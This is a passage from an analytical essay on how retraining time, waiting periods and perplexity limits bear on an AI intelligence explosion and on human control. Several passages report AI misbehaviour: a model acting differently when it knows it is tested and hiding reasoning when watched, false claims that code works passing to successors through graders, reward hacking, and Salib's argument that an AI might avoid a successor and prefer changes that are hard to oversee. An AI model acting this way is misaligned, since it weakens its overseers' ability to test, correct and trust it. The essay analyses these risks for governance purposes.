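2. A full retraining takes some minimum length of time.
3. The loop therefore cannot keep accelerating without limit.

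Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat retraining time as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. The other is the shortage of compute for experiments. If each generation of AI can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and every successor needs months of training, the laboratory spends most of its time waiting for training to finish.

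Nobody has measured how much retraining time would slow progress. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that frontier training runs take three months or more, but report no direct evidence on how much this would hold back progress. The group includes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Eth and Davidson. What follows therefore relies mostly on simple models, which show what would have to be true for the argument to work.

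### Gains that need no new base model

Recent models can improve greatly without a full retraining. DeepSeek's October update to V4.1-Flash, for example, made the model much better at agent tasks without one. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which a single improvement to fine-tuning, prompting or the harness often raised performance in a particular domain by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally by as much as a roughly hundredfold increase would. More efficient serving code also lets a laboratory run more AI researchers as soon as the code is deployed.

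It is less clear how long such gains could sustain an explosion. If AI researchers were doubling software efficiency every month, a fivefold gain would equal about ten weeks of progress. To keep up that pace, the laboratory would need another innovation of that size every ten weeks, and each would have to help with AI research in general, not just in one domain. The gains from harness changes seem to run out while the model stays fixed. Continued training allows further gains, but it keeps the old base model's size and usually most of its design.

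The weaker premise that the loop can make some progress without a new base model, but eventually needs one, is more plausible. If so, faster methods raise the average pace by improving the model in the months between base models, but the length of a full retraining still matters.

### Six doublings instead of five

A laboratory can also use better algorithms to shorten training. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, estimates how this would affect the pace of software progress. It assumes that AI already does all AI research. Its median estimate is that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten.

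That estimate leaves out training. Suppose a laboratory spends ten months finding improvements and then three months training a model that uses them. After five software doublings, its AI researchers find improvements twice as fast, so the research takes five months. If training still takes three months, the whole cycle falls from 13 months to 8, but it would have to fall to 6.5 for the overall pace to double.

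The laboratory closes the gap with a sixth doubling of software efficiency, which it uses to halve training time rather than to improve the model. Training now takes 1.5 months and the whole cycle takes 6.5. Software has become 64 times as efficient, but only a factor of 32 has gone into making models more capable.

The pace therefore doubles after six software doublings instead of five, which requires 20% more progress. Retraining always adds one doubling, so it matters most when the loop would otherwise accelerate very fast. The increase is 10% if ten doublings would have been enough without retraining, but 100% if one would have been enough.

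More recent estimates imply an effect larger than 20%. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses central values from Chan and colleagues' supplementary material, which imply that the pace of progress rises with software efficiency to the power 0.39. Software efficiency then has to double about 2.6 times (1/0.39) for the pace to double. Adding one for retraining raises this to about 3.6, an increase of nearly 40%.

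In each case the loop still accelerates. If a loop already meets the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, retraining makes it speed up more slowly but does not stop it from meeting that condition. Forethought acknowledges that this conclusion depends on the laboratory being able to keep halving its training time. The calculation also treats research and training as sequential, though in practice a laboratory does both at once.

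### Five months or sixteen

Forethought also simulated an explosion in a spreadsheet, where retraining made a much bigger difference. The simulation starts just after a training run of 100 days and 10²⁹ operations has produced an AI that can do all of a laboratory's research. The stock of chips stays fixed. In one version, every better algorithm immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. In the other, half the compute goes to research and half to training, and the researchers improve only as the new training accumulates.

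Both versions, with and without retraining, begin at the same pace. If the AI workforce stayed as productive as on the first day, software efficiency would double in about 35 days, roughly ten times as fast as when Forethought wrote the note. Efficiency goes to infinity after about 5 months without retraining and about 16 months with it, though infinity here marks only the point where the formula breaks down.

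The delay comes from the size of the original run. During the first 60 days the laboratory finds much better algorithms, but it has added only 30 days' worth of compute to a model that already had 100. Counting the better algorithms, the model's total effective training is just 1.6 times what it was at the start. It reaches 2.5 times after 100 days and 13 times after 200, by which time nearly all of the total comes from new training. (The note's prose gives a hundredfold rise after 200 days, which does not match its own table.)

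A shorter initial run reduces the delay, because new training outweighs the old sooner.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Initial run of 100 days | Initial run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | – |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take a little over three times as long with a 100-day training run, and two to two and a half times as long with a 30-day run. The bottom row also starts with software doubling faster, in about two weeks, so not all of its speed comes from the lower number in the first column.

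The second of Forethought's two tables mislabels that number as how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. If the label were right, higher numbers would mean faster progress, but in the table they mean slower progress. The two quantities are related, which may explain the mistake. If software doubles 1.5 times when cumulative research doubles, the AI workforce becomes 2^1.5, or 2.8, times as productive. The next doubling of research requires twice as much work, so it takes 2/2.8, or 71%, as long as the last one. The pace has therefore risen by half a doubling over 1.5 software doublings, so it takes 3 software doublings for the pace to double. If the table gave the quantity its label describes, the rows for 4.3, 3, 2 and 1.5 would read 1.3, 1.5, 2 and 3.

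The simulation also tests retraining less than its title suggests, because it never starts again from random weights. New training adds to the existing run, and the researchers benefit from it immediately. The researcher Ege Erdil built a version in which each new model does start from scratch, but Forethought's note does not give its results. Restarting would probably slow the explosion further. Losing the old training would matter less and less, since after 200 days it makes up only about a thirteenth of the total. The larger problem is that the laboratory could not use a new model for research until its training run was nearly over.

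### Why the two estimates differ

The estimates of a 20% delay and a threefold delay differ because they make different assumptions about when training runs get shorter. The six-doublings calculation assumes that a laboratory shortens its training runs in step with research, so by the time software progress is ten times as fast as today, a 100-day run takes 10 days. The simulation starts with progress already ten times as fast but training runs still taking 100 days. Forethought concludes that retraining matters more if the automation of research arrives suddenly, before laboratories have had time to shorten their runs.

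According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute. Laboratories have so far mostly used better algorithms to build better models rather than to shorten training runs.

That makes the simulation's starting point the more realistic of the two for now. Runs could still get shorter once progress is fast enough for a model to be out of date when it finishes training. Until then, a laboratory has little reason to shorten them.

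### Generation time and the singularity theorem

Both of Forethought's methods let training time shrink towards zero, or let new training take effect at once. The mathematics changes if every turn of the loop takes some minimum time. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* centres on this question. Ord calls the length of one turn, from one improved system to the next, the "generation time".

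Economists usually model recursive self-improvement as a smooth process, in which AI improves continuously and uses each gain immediately. In the standard model of this kind, growth that keeps speeding up reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. But real feedback moves in steps. If a microphone stands 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps. The steps in AI development can last months, which is too long to leave out of the model.

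Ord proves that a loop made of steps has a singularity only if it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition.** The generation times must add up to a finite total, even over infinitely many turns.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains must add up to more than any finite limit.

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, described a case in 1985 that meets both. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Once the computers are twice as fast, so are the researchers, and the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes half a year. The total is

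2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, making chips gets harder and a factory takes time to build, but the example shows what a singularity needs.

Generation time can fall towards zero without falling fast enough to produce a singularity. If successive generations took 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on (2 years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on), their total time would grow without limit. Only finitely many generations would then fit before any given date, and if each added a finite amount of capability, however large, capability would still be finite on that date. But if generation times shrink fast enough for their total to be finite, even small and diminishing gains can produce a singularity, as long as the gains add up without limit.

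A fixed minimum generation time breaks the Zeno condition. If each generation takes at least a month, at most 120 fit into ten years. The argument's conclusion is therefore right in one sense. If training takes a minimum time and there is no faster way to improve, the loop cannot reach infinity by any date.

Growth can still outpace any exponential even if the generation time never changes. Suppose each generation takes one month and squares the system's capability, starting from 2. Capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 in four months. It doubles once in the first month, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The doubling time falls towards zero while the generation time stays at one month, which is why Ord warns against treating one as a measure of the other.

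Li and colleagues reached a similar result with a continuous model, in which research never stops but each improvement helps the AI workforce only after a fixed deployment delay. With their illustrative numbers and no delay, capability becomes infinite in less than 17 months, but a delay of any length keeps it finite at all times. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, a thousandfold gain in capability would become a millionfold gain after 6.4 months and a trillionfold gain after another 6.4. The calculation unrealistically assumes that the returns to research stay constant forever, and Li and colleagues do not offer it as a forecast.

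The proof does not cover a system with a second, instant feedback route. Changes to a model's harness are the closest real example, but a laboratory still needs hours to find out whether a change helped. A faster route lowers the minimum generation time only if it can sustain the feedback loop by itself, which harness changes probably cannot do.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes in a literal singularity, and notes that even the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who did much to popularise the word, thought infinite knowledge in a finite world implausible. The theorem is still useful because it shows that the most extreme acceleration comes more from shorter turns than from larger gains, which indicates where that acceleration is likely to end.

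### Overlapping runs

A laboratory can start a training run before the previous one finishes. If each run takes three months and a new one starts every month, the laboratory gets a new model every month after the first three months, so the minimum length of a run may seem not to matter.

Overlapping training runs shortens the interval between releases, but not the time it takes for one generation to produce the next. Each model still uses methods that are at least three months old when it arrives, because the AI researchers that designed it came from an earlier run. If a new model finds a better training method on its first day, the first model to benefit arrives three months later at the earliest. With three runs sharing the chips, each also gets only a third of the compute.

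Overlap does help in other ways, because researchers can keep finding improvements during a run and the laboratory can put them into whichever run starts next. Forethought's six-doublings calculation is therefore too pessimistic on this point. The delay model of Li and colleagues already allows research to continue throughout a run, but still rules out a singularity.

When training runs overlap, release dates are also a poor measure of how long each cycle of self-improvement takes, because a laboratory may have started training the later model before it learned anything from the earlier one.

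### A loop with a one-month minimum

Progress can still accelerate until the loop reaches its minimum generation time. Suppose capability doubles on every turn of the loop. The first turn takes six months, and each later turn takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The loop reaches that minimum after 17 turns.

| Turns completed | Time elapsed | Length of next turn | Capability, compared with the start | Growth rate per year |
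|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 months | 1 | 4-fold |
| 5 | 25 months | 3.5 months | 32 | 10-fold |
| 10 | 39 months | 2.1 months | 1,024 | 53-fold |
| 17 | 50 months | 1 month | 131,072 | 4,096-fold |
| 27 | 60 months | 1 month | 134 million | 4,096-fold |

With no minimum turn length, infinitely many turns would fit into 60 months, and the loop would reach a singularity then. With the minimum, the growth rate stops rising after 50 months and capability remains finite, but growth is still fast. At month 60, capability is 134 million times its starting level and doubling every month.

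A longer minimum turn would limit growth much more. If no turn could take less than three months, about the length of a frontier training run, the loop would reach that minimum after seven turns and about 31 months. Growth would then stay at 16-fold a year, which is four times the starting rate instead of about a thousand times.

The numbers mean less than their precision suggests. "Capability" could stand for algorithmic efficiency, and a system 4,096 times as efficient is not 4,096 times as intelligent. Doubling on every turn is also a generous assumption. If each turn added a fixed amount instead, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear. Ord finds steady percentage gains quite plausible and describes a similar course: exponential growth at human speed, acceleration as the turns get shorter, faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

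AI progress could be dangerous with far less than 4,096-fold growth. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a year would bring a decade of progress. Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, if the returns to research stayed at their estimated level and no other bottleneck emerged.

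At ten times today's pace, research during a three-month training run would produce two and a half years' worth of progress. If all of that progress had to wait for the next base model, it would be released at once. Long training runs could therefore make progress slower on average but more abrupt, leaving fewer intermediate models for people to learn from.

In July 2026, Ord told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still considers one credible. His theorem supports only part of that view, because it limits the shape of an explosion but not its speed.

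### How short a training run could get

A laboratory can choose how long its training runs last, and faster progress favours shorter runs. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 35 days, and a laboratory wants the best possible model 100 days from now. It could start today and train for 100 days with today's methods, or wait 50 days and train for the remaining 50 with methods 2.7 times as efficient. The shorter run would use half the compute but have about 1.35 times the effective compute.

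More generally, if efficiency grows steadily and a run cannot adopt new methods once it has begun, effective compute on the finishing date is proportional to

d × 2^(−d/D)

where d is the length of the run and D is the time efficiency takes to double. This is highest when d is about 1.44 × D. If efficiency doubles every nine months, roughly the recent pace, the best run lasts about 13 months. If it doubles every 35 days, the best run lasts about 50 days, and if it doubles every week, about 10 days. Allowing for better chips and rising investment as well, Epoch AI calculates in its most aggressive scenario that runs should not exceed six months. The recent trend towards longer runs is therefore no evidence that runs would stay long in an explosion.

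Eth and Davidson describe how a lab might split the gains from better algorithms between shorter training runs and better models. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the lab could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. They argue that training time could eventually approach zero as long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last. They acknowledge that this may fail, because using efficiency gains to shorten runs leaves less for making AI better at research, perhaps too little to keep progress accelerating.

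A laboratory could also shorten retraining by putting more of its chips into one run. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending on compute in 2024. If spending is a fair guide to computing power, all of the company's research chips could have completed that year's final runs in about 35 days. But the company could not have run experiments during that time, and this speedup is available only once.

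More chips shorten a training run only if they can work on it at the same time. Training is a sequence of updates to the weights, and each update starts from the result of the one before. If a run needs a million updates and each takes at least one second, it lasts more than 11 days however many chips the laboratory has. Processing more data in each update reduces the number of updates, but with diminishing returns. Spreading a run over several sites adds chips, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5 according to Epoch AI, but the updates must still happen in order. Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because a program cannot score an attempt at a long task until the model has finished it.

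The methods may also need large runs to deliver their full benefit. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a few innovations that help more at larger scales. In that case, a laboratory that halved the compute for a run would lose some of that gain. The sixth doubling in Forethought's calculation would not be enough to halve the training time, and each further cut would require a larger efficiency gain than the last.

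None of these limits sets a precise minimum for retraining time. Because updates must run in sequence, pretraining as developers do it today probably takes at least days or weeks, though AI researchers might find methods with fewer steps. A three-month minimum seems implausible once progress is fast, because a laboratory that kept to it would lose to one that trained for six weeks. Every run also needs preparation and at least some testing, so a minimum near zero is equally implausible.

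### Waiting for chips

Improving hardware takes much longer than training a model. Epoch AI estimates how long laboratories wait for compute as investment increases.

| What the laboratory needs | Approximate wait |
|---|---|
| Purchased chips | 6 months |
| A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
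| A new cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait, though some projects go much faster. xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days, and Epoch AI says robots and AI planning could shorten construction further.

Waits for new hardware cannot slow a software intelligence explosion while it lasts, because by definition it runs on chips that laboratories already have. They matter if software progress depends on ever larger experiments or training runs. Each round of improvement would then have to wait for new data centres as well as new models, and would take a year or more. That delay would slow an explosion far more than a three-month training run would, and a laboratory could do much less to shorten it.

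## Retraining as a point of human control

Even if training runs are too short to prevent an intelligence explosion, they give people a chance to intervene. Training a new base model is a planned project with a start and an end, and the laboratory still has the old model if the new one turns out badly. In November 2026 the heads of research and business at the two leading laboratories proposed limits on AI development that rely partly on this chance to intervene. The success of those limits depends on how much of the improvement in AI requires training a new model.

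### Where people can stop

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large pretraining runs need so many chips and so much energy that regulators can track which companies are preparing one. Regulators can also use past runs to predict roughly how capable the next model will be. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what a company could report in advance, including the expected capabilities, the location and computing power of the cluster, and its security measures.

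When training ends, the new model's weights are fixed, and engineers can compare it with the old model on the same tests. They can do this before the new model reaches customers and, more importantly for recursive self-improvement, before it starts doing research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that companies' policies include schedules for such tests and conditions for halting development.

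Continuous improvement makes this harder. At the pace of Cursor's Composer, a developer would produce about 67 more checkpoints during a two-week test of one checkpoint, unless it paused updates. Each small update is likely to bring fewer surprises than a base model that combines months of research. But if a model gets slightly worse at following instructions every week, there is no obvious week to stop updating it.

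A pause for testing helps only if the tests work and the company acts on the results. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

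### How a flaw could pass to a new model

Starting from random weights removes whatever was wrong with the old weights, but the new model still learns from things the old one helped make. These include training data, code, practice tasks, and the programs or models (called graders) that score answers during reinforcement learning. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays an early example from SemiAnalysis, which said that Anthropic used the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus to write training data for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score its answers.

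Suppose a model tends to report that its code works without running it. If the laboratory uses this model to grade its successor, the grader may accept the same unsupported reports, and reinforcement learning will then teach the habit to a model with new weights. The successor may then grade the next model. If the old model also wrote the safety tests, those tests may not check for the problem.

Full retraining is a good remedy for a flaw that exists only in a model's weights. For other flaws, the laboratory also has to check the data and graders, preferably with tests that the old model did not help write. Composer, for example, learned to make broken tool calls because Cursor's reward excluded attempts that contained one. A new base model trained with the same reward could have learned to do the same, so Cursor had to fix the reward.

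### Whether an AI would want a successor

The law professor Peter Salib has argued that an AI may have a reason not to build a more capable successor. Like people who build AI, it may be unable to make sure that the successor will share its goals, and a successor with different goals could outcompete it or shut it down.

Salib's argument applies only to an AI that cares about what happens after it is replaced, recognises the danger and has some choice about whether to build its successor. A model that does the research it is told to do would build its successor anyway. An AI that had learned how to give a successor its own goals would also lose its reason to hold back, though people might then have more reason to worry.

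The argument is weaker for small updates to the same weights. The updated model starts out almost identical to the old one, and the old model can test it and ask for the earlier checkpoint back if its goals seem to have changed. The argument is weaker still for a harness change, which doesn't alter the weights. But small risks add up over many updates. If each update had an independent 1% chance of changing the model's goals in a way that mattered, the chance of at least one such change over 100 updates would be about 63%.

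An AI that reasoned as Salib describes might therefore prefer to improve itself through its harness and small updates. These changes are also the hardest for people to stop and test, so the AI's reluctance to build a successor would not be a dependable safeguard.

### Amodei's delay and waiting periods

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants to slow the self-improvement loop before pretraining and again before a finished model starts helping with research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he accepts that developing AI at full speed is no longer safe, but considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

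Anthropic has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human intentions). WPXI reports that no particular incident led to the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by January.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, research on alignment, security and safety is exempt from the wait.

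Amodei proposes a legally required, industry-wide wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei aims to prevent a fully automated loop ("full RSI") while allowing more ordinary uses of AI in research. The proposed law would also require a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would let the government block either step.

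The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks a 14-day wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would be enough for AI to escape human control. Six 14-day waits would postpone the loss of control by 84 days, even if nobody made progress during them. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. The wait is also short for testing, since some outside assessments of new models have taken more than 20 working days.

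### How much time the measures would buy

During a waiting period, a laboratory continues its research with the old model, so it loses only the extra progress the new model would have brought. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets research back by about 1.3 days of work at the new speed, and a 60-day wait by about 5.5 days. If the new model doubles the speed, those waits set it back by 7 and 30 days. The losses build up because each later model arrives late and then has its own waiting period.

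The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has used a model of AI progress to estimate the total effect. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives median delays to two milestones: an AI that can fully automate AI research, and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
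|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, used throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Postponing the pretraining run has much less effect. Lifland estimates that it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, although he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. It assumes that other research and development continues, so the postponed run benefits from better methods when it starts. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it improves by about 11% in six weeks. Anthropic can meanwhile keep improving its existing models through post-training.

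The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only significantly more capable models, and no legislature has passed it. All of these estimates are medians of very wide ranges.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model of AI progress as Lifland. They estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Their 14-day estimate is less than half of Häggström's 84 days, although he meant his to be generous. Their results do not independently support Lifland's, because any error in the shared model would affect both.

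If the estimates are roughly right, none of these measures comes close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped for in a September essay, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. An agency could get closer by lengthening the wait. Even two months could be valuable if people used them well. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI research to become fully automated during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down, so two months would be a sizeable part of the time left.

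### Whether outsiders can check

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run, and that outsiders may not learn when it starts. It raises the same objection to the 14-day wait. Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and has not promised to publish a record of what the new model was used for.

The delay has some outside support. In its share prospectus, filed on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors that it was putting off a pretraining run by more than a month. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did reschedule something. However, Zvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic also said in the prospectus that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

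Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside the company with roughly an employee's access, so they could check whether the company follows the training and safety practices it describes. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. This could work well for the 14-day wait, because a laboratory's computers can record which model each research job uses. Evaluators would find it harder to judge whether a project on monitoring AI agents, for example, was really meant to make the agents more capable.

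Evaluators also need enough access to do their job. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi complains that laboratories have not given them the full access they promised because the laboratories want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's cuts to the public version of METR's assessment similarly limited what outside readers could see.

### Pachocki's limits on prediction error

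In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes limiting how good models can get before safety methods catch up. Developers would agree on a limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's tools for reading a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit.

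Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. To calculate it, engineers average −log p over text or code the model has not trained on, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A lower value means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a value of 0.76 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.76), or about 47%.

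| Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the right token | What Pachocki reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

Training programs calculate prediction error continuously, so engineers could in principle stop a run when the error reached the limit. The measure also stays the same whether people or AI systems designed the training method. Pachocki thinks that as soon as 2027, AI could produce fundamental advances in pretraining faster than safety research could keep up.

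The table also shows why the limit would be hard to choose. Small improvements in prediction have come with large and unexpected changes in what models can do. Pachocki adds that nobody knows the lowest possible error on this data, and that as models approach it, ever smaller improvements will represent larger gains in intelligence. Evenly spaced limits would therefore allow larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

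Scores from different companies are comparable only if the companies use the same test data and split text into tokens the same way. Microsoft has shown that this is possible, with Zvi reporting that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agreement is much less developed. Reuters found that Pachocki had not said what the milestone would be, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

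### Gains from post-training and the harness

A limit on perplexity alone would not have restrained much of OpenAI's recent progress. Zvi points out that the perplexity of the company's base models stayed about the same from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over that time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and its products became far more capable. This supports SemiAnalysis's view that post-training produced the company's gains over a long period, although changes in how OpenAI splits text into tokens may have distorted the scores. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, which is one reason to include other measurements in the limit.

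Amodei's waiting period depends on capability instead, so it could cover an old base model with much better post-training. But a laboratory could make ten small updates, none significantly better than the one before, and end up with a far more capable model without ever going through a waiting period. The law could prevent this by comparing each update with the last model that did go through one. It would also have to require testing models in their best harness, or the tests would miss gains made without changing the weights.

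The European Union's AI Act shows how hard it is to use training compute to decide what counts as a new model. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The table applies that fraction to changes described earlier, as if another company had made them.

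| Change | New training compared with the original | More than a third? |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 to K2.5 | Nearly 100% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 to V3.2 | 12% in further pretraining, plus more than 10% in post-training | Probably not |
| Olmo 3 to Olmo 3.1 Think | About 8% | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine's harness edits | None | No |

Under a test based on compute, the harness edits would never count, although they more than doubled the agent's score on SWE-bench. Such a test is a reasonable way to avoid burdening every small company that adjusts a model, but it is a poor measure of how much more capable the model has become.

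The one-third test is also meant for companies that modify other developers' models. The Commission treats a developer's own later training as part of the same model's lifecycle, and the developer's duties continue throughout it. This approach is better for self-improvement inside a laboratory because the duties do not depend on whether an update counts as a new model.

Even measuring the compute is difficult. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two published sets of guidelines, one from an industry group and a draft from the Commission, and says it remains unclear which activities to count. If a company spent 25% of the original compute on further training and another 10% on having a large model write the training data, whether it crossed the threshold would depend on whether the 10% counted.

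Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that laboratories use for AI research. The cap would apply whether the chips were training a new base model, updating an old one or running agents that rewrite a harness, so nobody would have to decide when a model was new. It would slow harness changes the least because they need little compute, but the gains from those changes also seem to run out soonest while the model stays fixed.
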